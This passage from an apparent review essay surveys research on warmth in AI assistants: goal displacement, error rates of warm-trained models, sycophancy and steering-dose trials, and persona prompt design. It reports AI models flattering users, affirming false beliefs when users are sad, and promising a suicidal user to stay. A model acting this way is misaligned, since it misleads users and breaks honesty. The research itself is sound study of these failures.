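Warmth can displace help partly because people want replies of a reasonable length, which leaves less room for help when comfort is added. In the invented clinic example, both replies are just over 50 words long, but only 15 words of the warm one concern the phone call. A model can get around this limit by writing more. Conflicting aims are a harder problem because writing more doesn't resolve the conflict. An instruction to soothe someone conflicts with telling them that they have missed a deadline, misjudged a friend or got a fact wrong.

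### What remains without the reassurance

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call it goal displacement when reassurance replaces the content that would have advanced the user's stated goal. They detect it with a deletion test, in which a rater mentally removes every sentence that only comforts, validates or encourages, then judges whether the rest is still a proper reply. In the warm clinic reply, only the advice to "be honest about how you feel and ask for an update" would remain.

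Their example is a frightened person who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good reply can acknowledge the fear, but it also includes advice to file for unemployment benefits today, since processing takes two to three weeks. When warmth displaces content, the reply contains advice to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, with the practical steps omitted or buried.

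Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios, gave them to 18 models and scored 4,134 replies. In 130 scenarios, a hard fact such as an eligibility cutoff ruled out the obvious answer, and in half of those the user was also distressed. Five models never displaced the answer in any of the 130, while the small model Llama 3 8B did so in 37.7% of them. The rate was 17.0% for GPT-4o and zero for its successor, GPT-5.4. When users were calm and no such fact ruled out the obvious answer, the rate across all models was 0.7%.

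The models had no system prompt, so these rates describe their default behavior. They show that displacement happens and that several recent models avoid it in a first reply, but they don't show how much an instruction to be warm would increase it. A developer could measure this by running the same scenarios with and without that instruction.

Practical help can also displace comfort. In another 35 scenarios, where the user wanted only emotional support, the most capable models offered solutions instead in 8.2% of replies, and Mistral 7B did so in 41.9%. An instruction to be warm might make an assistant more responsive to these users.

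Displacement differs from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. A sycophantic reply can praise a poor plan and still explain the steps and the main obstacle. Two people rated 80 replies for both problems and found 28 that were sycophantic and 6 that showed displacement, including 3 that showed both. A developer who tests a warm persona for only one problem could therefore miss the other.

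### Models trained to be warm

Besides leaving things out, a warm model may make more mistakes. The main evidence is the *Nature* study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the warmly rewritten conversations described earlier. The conversations included factual, technical, creative and advice requests. The rewriting was meant to change only the style, and the researchers checked this by comparing 50 of the new replies with the originals.

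They then gave each original model and its warm counterpart questions with clear answers, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some versions of the questions included a remark about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model or the stakes, and some included a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marking against people's judgements. The analysis covered 439,792 responses.

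Training models to be warm raised their error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points, a large change given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The rise was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. In their summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" that can sometimes provide relief.

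The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points, and warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm the belief. In the researchers' example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The reply responds to both the feeling and the belief, but it fails the user by affirming something false.

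Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to its style, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. On general tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. They also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, but the result shows that training on these conversations doesn't inevitably increase errors.

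Shorter replies explain little of the effect. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warm training from 7.43 points to 6.99. Conflicting aims could explain why the gap was wider when users were sad or held false beliefs, since corrections are probably least welcome then. They don't explain why errors also rose on plain questions, where users expressed neither sadness nor a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that because warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, a model trained on such text may have learned to associate a warm style with softened truths.

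### Prompts that ask for warmth

These results come from models trained to be warm, so they may not apply to models instructed to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this separately by giving Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o the same warmth instructions in a system prompt. Accuracy again tended to fall, but less than after training and less consistently across models and tasks. When the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b.

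Other tests of prompting gave mixed results. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline prompt asked for direct answers without emotional language, and others asked for increasing amounts of empathy. As the prompts asked for more empathy, GPT-4o-mini's score on mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt modelled on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%.

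With Llama, the same prompt raised the mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6% but halved the medical reasoning score, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed prompt helped Llama reason through the mathematics problems. If so, the improvement had little to do with warmth. The baseline was also probably colder than a default model, and both models are small and old by current standards. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a developer would lose by adding warmth to a current model.

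The same experiment suggests that some of the loss comes from applying warmth to everything. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional content and directness on factual content kept GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score within 1.1 points of the baseline. It also produced the model's best trivia score.

Errors do more harm if users also accept them more readily, as people did with the warm chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' information-search experiment.

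### A friend's warmth and a therapist's

A warm persona often implies a relationship, such as the close friendship in Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested how much the relationship matters. They had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no persona, once as "a close friend" of the poster, and once as the poster's licensed therapist. Neither persona prompt mentioned warmth.

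Two other language models then scored each reply for three kinds of behaviour. Soothing means comforting or calming someone or affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction or gently questioning their moral judgement. Endorsing means agreeing with their account of what caused the problem or who is to blame, or intensifying the emotion. If someone writes, "My sister forgot my birthday because she's never cared about me," then "That must have hurt" would be soothing, asking whether something else could explain it would be reframing, and saying the sister is clearly selfish would be endorsing.

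The table shows how each persona's replies differed from the default, in standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. More comfort therefore doesn't have to mean less challenge. The kind of relationship affects how much endorsement or reframing comes with the comfort, so "be a supportive friend" and "be warm" are different instructions.

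Most of these shifts are small. The difference in endorsing grew when the researchers adjusted for reply length, so length doesn't explain it. But the therapist's lead in soothing disappeared after the same adjustment, so the therapist's replies may have combined comfort and challenge partly because they were longer.

Readers had trouble noticing the difference. Chi and colleagues showed 94 adults the three replies to a post without revealing the personas. On a scale from 0 to 4, helpfulness averaged 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, with no reliable difference between them. Most lay readers noticed only 60% of the instances of endorsing that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Even experts find endorsing hard to judge, and the two clinical raters agreed on it much less than on soothing.

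Endorsing isn't always a fault either, since the sister may really be selfish. The study covered only first replies, and its readers judged answers to someone else's problem. It doesn't show that the friend persona harmed anyone, or how understood the original posters would have felt. But a user who wants to be taken seriously could easily find agreement more validating than a question, even when the question would help them more.

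### A supportive teammate and a challenging one

In a five-week classroom experiment, people who had to work with a supportive assistant did notice something missing. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 17 teams of university students for *Out of sync*, and 48 students agreed to the use of their data. Each team worked on problems in a weekly group chat of about ten minutes with Alex Ivy, an AI teammate that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and decided when to speak.

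Nine teams got a challenging version, which asked what-if questions when the group agreed too quickly and pointed out people the group hadn't considered. The other eight got a supportive version, which invited quiet members to contribute and acknowledged ideas others had overlooked. Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session the researchers analysed. The difference was very large (Hedges' *g* = 1.57, a measure similar to Cohen's *d*), but with so few teams the true figure could plausibly be between 0.48 and 2.66. Some students called the supportive version an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man".

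These ratings don't isolate the effect of warmth, because the researchers barred the supportive version from proposing solutions or evaluating ideas. The challenging version couldn't lecture or give final answers, but it could raise new points about the task. Students may therefore have disliked the lack of content rather than the encouragement. Helpfulness ratings were also higher in sessions where the AI wrote more. The experiment, which had no default version for comparison, shows what can happen when relational behaviour replaces content, but not whether a persona that allows both would have the same problem.

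The teams' view of their own collaboration changed differently. After each session, students rated how well they had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive version began with lower scores than the others and ended with higher ones (*g* = 1.30). The AI's efforts to include quiet members may have gradually worked, or the students may have bonded over their annoyance with the AI. The teams that found the AI least helpful improved most, which fits the second explanation, but 17 teams are too few to tell which explanation is right.

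### Whether training can remove the trade-off

One reply to this evidence is that warmth reduces accuracy only when developers add it crudely, and that better training can prevent the loss. Shi and colleagues argue that the *Nature* study lacked a necessary control, a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source and found that the original replies harmed performance about as much as warm ones. Both versions cut Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions by 9 points, but only the original replies lowered its mathematics score, by 14 points. They attribute much of the harm to the mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions.

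The cold-trained models in Ibrahim and colleagues' *Nature* study seem to contradict this, since they largely kept their accuracy. But the experiments differ. GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold replies in the *Nature* study, whereas Shi and colleagues' neutral replies were ChatGPT's originals. Shi and colleagues also used smaller models than those in the cold-training test, and about ten times as many conversations. Neither team trained a model on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a neutral tone, which would help separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the replies' source.

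In a second experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write two sets of answers to the same 4,803 prompts. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm where users sought agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm answers did little harm on most tests, and it worked at least as well as training on the varied ones for medical questions and common misconceptions.

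The exception was a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. All three models scored lower after uniformly warm training than before it or after training on varied tones. Llama's score, for example, fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with varied tones. Good training data therefore prevented most of the loss in knowledge but not the loss in honesty.

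Later stages of training may help more. Ariel and Laban tested OLMo-2, an open model whose successive training stages are available. In scenarios that combined distress with a hard constraint, the model displaced the answer 52.3% of the time both before and after fine-tuning on example replies. After the next stage, which trained it to favour the better of two replies, the rate fell to 13.8%.

Commercial developers have also reduced sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison (2026), reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic used training data aimed at relationship guidance to halve the rate in that area between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and other areas improved too. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had made GPT-5 warmer without increasing sycophancy in its internal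 tests (BGR, *AI Personality Changes*). The added warmth consisted of small touches such as "Good question".

Reducing sycophancy can make a model's replies too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic found that it gave slightly more of these "wet blanket" replies.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, found a much larger trade-off when they used prompts. They tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement or shared something personal. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share of conversations in which the model ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Telling a model to be accurate can therefore make it worse at acknowledging what users say, much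 as telling it to soothe them can make it less likely to correct them.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tested a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth on four of the models. Sycophancy fell by roughly half or more from its original level, to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but remained 5 to 18 percentage points higher than with the prompt that put accuracy first. The models failed to acknowledge users properly in at most 2 of 110 conversations. The researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

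## How much warmth, and for how long

Telling an assistant to keep its warmth proportionate doesn't specify how much warmth it should show. The steering trials by Kirk and colleagues give the most direct evidence, because the researchers could turn relational behaviour up or down within a single model. They also followed participants for four weeks, long enough for participants to get used to the assistant's manner.

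### Setting the dose

Before the main trials, the researchers tested the steering setting, λ, on 297 people. Each person read three prepared conversations, one at zero (the model's normal behaviour), one colder and one warmer, and then chatted with the model at a randomly chosen setting. They rated it on scales from 0 to 100, such as cold to warm, tool to friend and confusing to clear. This calibration study used settings from −1.5 to +1.5, but the replies seemed to deteriorate at those extremes, so the main trials stayed between −1 and +1.

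Two trials followed, both with adults in the UK. In the shorter one, 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed to the end. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a setting of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised the topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model had notes on earlier conversations.

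After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likeable, engaging and helpful the assistant was. Every Friday, those in the longer trial also rated their attachment to it and how well it understood them, using the pooled score described earlier. In the policy conversations, the model had instructions to argue for one side, so about half the participants were rating an assistant that was trying to persuade them.

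### A moderate dose had the most appeal

Appeal, meaning how likeable and engaging people found the assistant, was highest at 0.5 and lower at 1. Attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future also peaked at 0.5. The warm versions' helpfulness ratings averaged only 0.22 points out of 100 higher than the cold ones', so relational behaviour made the conversations more pleasant without making them seem more useful.

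That comparison pools the two warm settings and the two cold ones, and leaves out zero, the model's normal behaviour. It shows whether warm beats cold, but most developers don't face that choice. The dose curve is more relevant to them because it includes zero. It suggests that adding a moderate amount of warmth makes an assistant more appealing, and that adding a large amount loses at least some of that gain. With only five settings, the trials can't locate the peak exactly, so the most appealing dose could be 0.4 or 0.6, for example.

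### One instruction, three models

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that appeal follows a symmetric curve peaking at 0.5, and that the default model sits at 0.28, Kirk and colleagues' estimate for the median 2025 model. An instruction that adds 0.22 takes the model to the peak. One that adds 0.44 takes it to 0.72, which is 0.22 past the peak and exactly as appealing as the default. Any smaller increase therefore improves appeal, and any larger one reduces it.

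For a default at *d* and a peak at *p*, the break-even addition is:

2 × (*p* − *d*)

The result is sensitive to where the peak is. The break-even addition would be only 0.24 if the peak were at 0.4, and 0.64 if the peak were at 0.6.

The table shows what happens when the same instruction adds 0.4 to three different models. Appeal is rated from 0 to 100 and is assumed to fall below its peak by 10 times the squared distance from 0.5. The multiplier of 10 and the starting points of the reserved and warm models are invented.

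| Model | Setting before | Setting after | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved model | −0.20 | 0.20 | +4.0 |
| Median 2025 model | 0.28 | 0.68 | +0.2 |
| Warm model | 0.50 | 0.90 | −1.6 |

The instruction helps the reserved model, makes almost no difference to the median one and harms the warm one. A developer who copies a successful persona from one model to another could therefore get the opposite result.

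The same prompt wording increases relationship-seeking by different amounts in different models. When the researchers compared steering with prompting, one step up in a prompt's wording raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's relationship-seeking score by the same amount that a 0.77 increase on the dial would have raised Llama's. For GPT-4o, the same step was equivalent to an increase of about 0.33. If both models had started at 0.28, that step would have taken Claude past the break-even point but not GPT-4o.

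Defaults also change. The researchers found a rise in newer models of roughly 0.4 on the dial per year. At that rate, the median model would have gone from 0.28 to the peak in about seven months, after which any extra warmth from a prompt would have reduced its appeal. The trend may have changed since then, so developers need to measure the default of the model they are using now.

The curve could also reconcile experiments that seem to disagree. If the default is well below the peak, a relational prompt has plenty of room to help. That may have been the case in Telari and colleagues' experiment, where the default did about as well as a factual chatbot. Kadambi and colleagues found clear gains between minimal and medium warmth but little or none between medium and maximal, which could happen if medium and maximal warmth lay on opposite sides of the peak. An experiment that compared only two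 doses, equally far from the peak on either side, would give them equal ratings and find that warmth made no difference, even though a dose between them would have done better.

This explanation is easy to apply after the fact, because a curve that rises and then falls can account for a benefit, a harm or no effect. To test it, researchers would have to measure the warmth of the default and warm versions on the same scale before collecting users' ratings. Scoring the text alone may not be enough. In the fitness-coach trial, Li and colleagues scored 237 conversations and found that the non-empathetic coach expressed significantly less empathy on all three dimensions, yet some participants rated it the most empathetic of the three coaches.

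The worked example also concerns appeal, which differs from perceived responsiveness. Someone can enjoy talking to a cheerful assistant without thinking it understands them. In the longer trial, ratings of the two changed differently over the four weeks.

### Twenty conversations later

The warm versions lost much of their advantage over the month. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth the lead was only 4, partly because people came to like the cold versions more. People's mood was also better after talking to a warm version, by about 3 points on average, but this benefit shrank too.

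Perceived understanding fell in every condition, by an average of 1.7 points a week. The decline was half a point a week faster for each additional unit of warmth (λ), so it was about 2.2 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.2 at the coldest.

People's sense of being understood fell faster with warmer assistants. This fits the earlier probability example, in which users learn to discount sympathy that appears in every reply. But discounting can explain only a small part of the drop, because people also felt less understood over time by the coldest assistants, which gave them little sympathy to discount. People may have grown tired of the daily task, or noticed the model's limits as they talked to it more.

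Averaged over the month, the warm versions scored 10 points higher for perceived understanding than the cold ones, so these results don't show that warmth simply backfires. If the lead shrank at a constant rate, it would have gone from about 11 points in the first weekly survey to about 9 in the last. The 10-point figure excludes the unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether people felt better understood with a warm version than with no steering.

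Perceived understanding doesn't always fall as people keep using an assistant. In the two-week trial in *PAIR*, ratings of the agent's understanding and warmth showed no reliable trend, and the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Participants wrote about 4% fewer characters per turn with each passing day. Some had learned how little they needed to type, but one shared less because the agent's advice had become repetitive. A developer couldn't tell these reasons apart from message length alone.

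*Tailored to you* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with versions personalised through memory or a survey. People's ratings of usefulness also rose slightly over the sessions for all of them. In the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised versions than from the standard one, but those with the survey-based version caught up over time. A one-session test would have underrated that version, though it would have overrated warmth in the steering trial.

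### Liking it less and wanting it more

People can want an assistant more even as they enjoy it less. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking versions became less appealing over time, but each week the participants who used them were sadder that their conversations were over. At the end, these participants rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in the future 5.8 points higher than those who used relationship-avoiding versions.

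Kirk and colleagues also let participants say goodbye to the assistant at the end, for no extra pay. After a month, 44% did, compared with 28% after a single session. The researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter trial, so the extra conversations may not explain the whole difference. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also frequent at the coldest setting, perhaps because people were curious how such a businesslike assistant would respond.

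Individual responses varied widely around the averages. About 45% of participants came to like the assistant more and to miss it more, while 19% declined on both measures. Another 13% liked it more without missing it more, and 23% missed it more while liking it less. The researchers treat this last pattern as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 20 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern.

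People who discussed personal and emotional matters felt 3.5 points better understood than those who discussed policy, and they found the conversations more engaging at first. But their enjoyment fell more steeply, while their reliance on the assistant grew. The gap in reliance between the two groups widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

Given these findings, measuring how often people use an assistant is a poor substitute for asking them whether they feel understood. A warm assistant could keep its users even as they felt less understood. It also might not benefit them much, since using a warm version for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

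### Why the warmest setting lost appeal

Incoherent replies are unlikely to explain the lower appeal at λ = 1, because participants in the calibration study rated coherence separately from warmth. Automatic scoring also showed that steering reduced coherence by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version was warmer than people expect a machine to be. They compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human.

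Violated expectations and uncanny discomfort would produce different patterns. Expectations vary from person to person and change with experience, so if they were the cause, people used to companion apps should mind the warmest version less, and the penalty should shrink as users get to know the assistant. If uncanny discomfort were the cause, the penalty should depend on how close to human the assistant seems, and there should be none for a kind reply from something that is plainly software. *Tailored to you* asked people how creepy they found the chatbot, and personalisation made no reliable difference. But a chatbot can know about a user without seeming human, so this result is weak evidence about the warmest setting.

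Users seem to bring expectations from one AI system to another. According to *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion carried their perceptions of it over to a new chatbot, and these perceptions then changed from week to week.

Before the steering trials, the researchers sorted people into enthusiasts for relationship-seeking AI (56%) and sceptics (44%). Enthusiasts became more attached overall, but the researchers found no reliable sign that the two groups reacted differently to a warm version combined with emotional topics. This counts slightly against an explanation based on prior expectations, but it isn't a proper test, because the comparison didn't single out the warmest setting and what people want from AI may differ from what they expect of it.

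Perceived understanding may also have fallen because a warm manner raised users' hopes of being understood and later replies disappointed them. On a scale from tool to friend, participants placed the warm versions 14.5 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones. That view had formed by the end of the first week and then hardly changed, while perceived understanding kept falling. People may have kept judging the assistant as they would a friend and found that it fell short. If so, notes on earlier conversations might be expected to help. They improved some measures of the relationship over time but made no difference to most, so support for this idea is patchy.

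Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, accounts for a different result, the shrinking lead in engagement. Each person kept the same setting throughout, so the lead must have shrunk because of time or repeated use. But habituation can't explain why someone would dislike the warmest version on first use. If appeal already dropped at λ = 1 in the first session, that would suggest violated expectations or uncanny discomfort. A drop that appeared only in later sessions would suggest habituation, which should also ease after a break. The follow-up to the shorter trial doesn't test whether the effect eases, because it was a survey without another conversation.

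The trials can therefore distinguish changes over time from the effect of dose, and they make incoherent replies an unlikely cause. They don't show whether violated expectations or uncanny discomfort explains the reaction, because both predict that the most relational version will put people off.

The vector also did more than make the model friendlier. The researchers' definition of relationship-seeking includes claims of lived experience. If the assistant says it also struggled in its first job, a user may object to the falsehood rather than the warmth. Raising the setting from −1.5 to +1.5 also increased the model's average sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants at the warmest setting could have been reacting to invented memories, flattery, displays of emotion or a mixture of these.

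Invented experiences don't always put people off. In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, people who were told that their partner was an AI still grew closer to it, even though it described the life of a fictional student. The exchanges were short, so they don't show how people would react to such claims over a month.

A prompt that asks for kindness without giving the assistant a life story adds only part of what the vector added. If the invented experiences caused the drop in appeal, a developer could add more warmth than the dose curve suggests before appeal fell. If flattery or displays of emotion caused it, leaving out the life story would help less. Researchers could test this by increasing expressions of sympathy while keeping claims of experience and agreement with the user constant.

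## Writing a persona that responds instead of performing warmth

A developer writing a system prompt can choose which relational behaviours to include, for example by keeping sympathy but leaving out flattery and invented memories. The usual wording, "be warm and caring", names a trait and leaves the model to work out which behaviours express it, and when. A developer can instead name a specific behaviour, such as using the detail that matters most to this user, and say when the model should do it.

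### One prompt, rewritten

The prompts and replies in this example are invented. A university might write this trait-based prompt for its IT help desk:

> You are the IT help desk assistant. You are warm, caring and encouraging. Always make students feel heard and supported.

A version built from acts and conditions might read:

> You are the IT help desk assistant. Write politely and plainly, in the same voice throughout. Build each answer around the detail that most changes it, such as a deadline or a step the student has already tried. If a detail you need is missing, ask for it. If the student mentions a feeling or a serious consequence, respond to it in one sentence that fits what they wrote, then help, unless they want to talk first. If they mention neither, leave out sympathy, praise and encouragement. Correct mistakes even when the student is upset. Don't claim to have feelings or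 experiences, and don't promise to be there later. If the student asks for a warmer or cooler manner, keep to it.

One student writes, "I changed my password this morning and now my phone won't join the campus wifi. My laptop's fine." With the trait prompt, the assistant replies, "Oh no, wifi problems are so frustrating! Your phone probably still has your old password saved, so forget the campus network in your settings and join again with the new one. You've got this!" With the conditional prompt, it replies, "Since your laptop connects, the new password works and your phone is probably still using the old one. Forget the campus network in your phone's settings, then join again."

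Another student writes, "I saved a blank document over my dissertation and it's due at noon tomorrow. I feel sick. It's not in the recycle bin." The assistant with the trait prompt replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly stressful! Be kind to yourself, because everyone makes mistakes. You could check the recycle bin or look for an earlier version of the file. Whatever happens, I'm here for you!"

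With the conditional prompt, the reply is, "That's a horrible thing to find the day before it's due, but you may well be able to get it back. Overwritten files don't go to the recycle bin, so you needn't worry that it isn't there. If you keep the file in OneDrive, you can open it in Word, choose File > Info > Version History, and open the last copy from before the mistake. Is it in OneDrive, or only on your laptop?"

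Both wifi replies contain the same fix, so the trait prompt adds only a few seconds of reading for that student. The dissertation replies differ more. The trait version suggests a step the student has already taken and barely explains the one that might work. The conditional version also expresses sympathy, but ties it to the deadline. A capable model could write the better reply with either prompt, and none of the experiments covered here directly compared trait wording with act wording. The evidence for the rewrite is therefore indirect, and it is stronger for some lines of the rewritten prompt than for others.

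### Asking for acts

The line about building the answer around a detail applies the earlier point that a reply shows understanding only in the parts that depend on the message. The study of filmed couples, the *PAIR* trial and Kadambi and colleagues' experiment on empathy all give it some support.

The prompt says to build on the detail because telling the assistant to repeat it could easily produce another formula, like the routine paraphrases in the templated replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied. "So you've changed your password and your phone won't connect" would add nothing to the wifi reply. The remark about the laptop helps because it explains the diagnosis.

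A prompt that names an act also needs to specify when the model should do it. *Who Cares?* (Branch and Covaci, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's answers to the same three messages under two contrasting system prompts. The act in the empathic prompt was to acknowledge the user's feelings before giving practical guidance. The procedural prompt ruled out emotional language and required facts and next steps.

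One user wrote that an application had been rejected and the notice was unclear, and asked what had happened and what to do next. The user hadn't mentioned any feelings, but the empathic assistant began with "I'm sorry you're dealing with that." Both assistants asked to see the notice, but the procedural one was slightly more specific about how it would help. It said it would look for the stated reason, the evidence, the deadline and the options for review or appeal, while the empathic one promised to identify the reason and explain the next step.

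### Sympathy when the message calls for it

Conditional warmth should make sympathy more informative and over-accommodation less likely. Shi and colleagues' comparison of prompts gives some evidence that conditional warmth also protects accuracy. The evidence that users prefer it is weak. Li and colleagues tested a fitness coach that chose its empathy according to each message, and users rated it no more useful than the simpler versions.

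Conditions also create a new kind of error, because the model can miss distress. Suppose that it recognises 90% of distressed messages and wrongly sees distress in 5% of the others. These invented rates give the following results for every 1,000 messages:

| Distressed messages | Instruction | Users given sympathy they don't need | Distressed users given none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Always sympathise | 800 | 0 |
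| 200 | Sympathise on a cue | 40 | 20 |
| 700 | Always sympathise | 300 | 0 |
| 700 | Sympathise on a cue | 15 | 70 |

Which instruction is better depends on how much worse it is to ignore a distressed person than to comfort someone who doesn't need it. If *p* is the share of distressed messages, *h* the share of those that the model recognises and *f* its rate of false alarms, the two instructions do equal harm when ignoring a distressed person is this many times worse:

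(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *h*))

For the help desk, where a fifth of messages come from distressed people, warmth toward everyone is the better policy only if ignoring a distressed person is more than 38 times as bad as offering unneeded comfort, so sympathy on a cue is probably better. For a bereavement service where 70% of messages come from distressed people, the threshold is only about 4. Many people would say that ignoring a grieving person is more than four times as bad as offering a stranger unneeded comfort. If so, the service should be warm with everyone.

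The cue for warmth should be something the user wrote, not a guess about what sort of person they are. A model might class someone as anxious or slow because of spelling mistakes or a simple question, and elderspeak begins with the same kind of guess. Conditional warmth could then offend more than uniform warmth, because the assistant has singled the user out.

Some settings call for less warmth even when the user is upset. Branch and Covaci point out that a government chatbot that commiserates over a rejected application seems to take the user's side, although it represents the institution that made the decision. They also discuss a user with possible dementia who tells the assistant that it sounds like their daughter and asks it to come and sit with them. If the reply is warm, such a user may miss the explanation that the assistant isn't a person who can visit, so Branch and Covaci favour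 stating plainly that it is a computer and helping the user reach a relative or caregiver.

Branch and Covaci's third case is a user with suicidal thoughts who asks the assistant to stay with them. The empathic reply promised to stay, which the assistant can't do once the session ends. They suggest a brief acknowledgement followed by prominent steps towards human help. Their analysis is a careful reading of one model's replies, and they didn't test how users would react. They cite an experiment with a vaccination chatbot in which supportive phrasing made people feel less autonomous when the chatbot more often failed to answer their questions. That supports the idea that warmth raises expectations, and it gives developers a reason to improve a chatbot's answers before they work on its tone.

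### When a plain manner is the failure

The user who asked the assistant to stay was asking for company, and Branch and Covaci acknowledge that the procedural reply could seem dismissive. That reply began by classifying the message, in clinical language, as a sign of "acute distress and possible risk of self-harm". Branch and Covaci think the empathic reply might make someone in that position more likely to keep seeking help.

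A reserved assistant can therefore under-accommodate, or adapt too little to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy-first prompt and Ariel and Laban's support-only scenarios both produced such failures, and Telari and colleagues found that a warm prompt can improve on a cool default. A developer whose assistant is cool by default, or whose users mostly come to talk, has good reason to ask for more warmth. The conditional prompt allows for this by telling the model to let a student talk before fixing anything.

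Banning all relational behaviour would repeat the trait prompt's mistake, because it also fixes the assistant's manner before the user has written anything. Culture matters too, since a sentence that states the user's feeling outright may suit some readers and embarrass others. Branch and Covaci cite work arguing that most language models show empathy in an explicit, English style, whereas empathy in Chinese conversation is more indirect.

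### A steady voice

The rewritten prompt specifies one voice throughout because the chatbot in *The Adaptation Paradox* seemed less adaptive when its style instruction changed at every turn. The content can still change completely from one reply to the next.

Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, offer some further support. They asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week, then showed them messages GPT-4o might have sent at those moments to encourage physical activity. Four of the eight configurations used the person's personality test scores, so that an agreeable person, for example, might get a warmer tone. People rated individual tailored messages no higher than the others, but those who saw a higher proportion of tailored messages rated the messages overall as more personalised, appropriate and professional.

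Hofer and colleagues suggest that rapport builds through repeated exposure to a consistent style. Their data allow other explanations, because the model decided whether to send a message for each recalled moment. The proportion of tailored messages wasn't random, so it may have reflected differences between the people or their situations. Together, the two studies make a stable persona a sensible default, but neither varied stability on its own.

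### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

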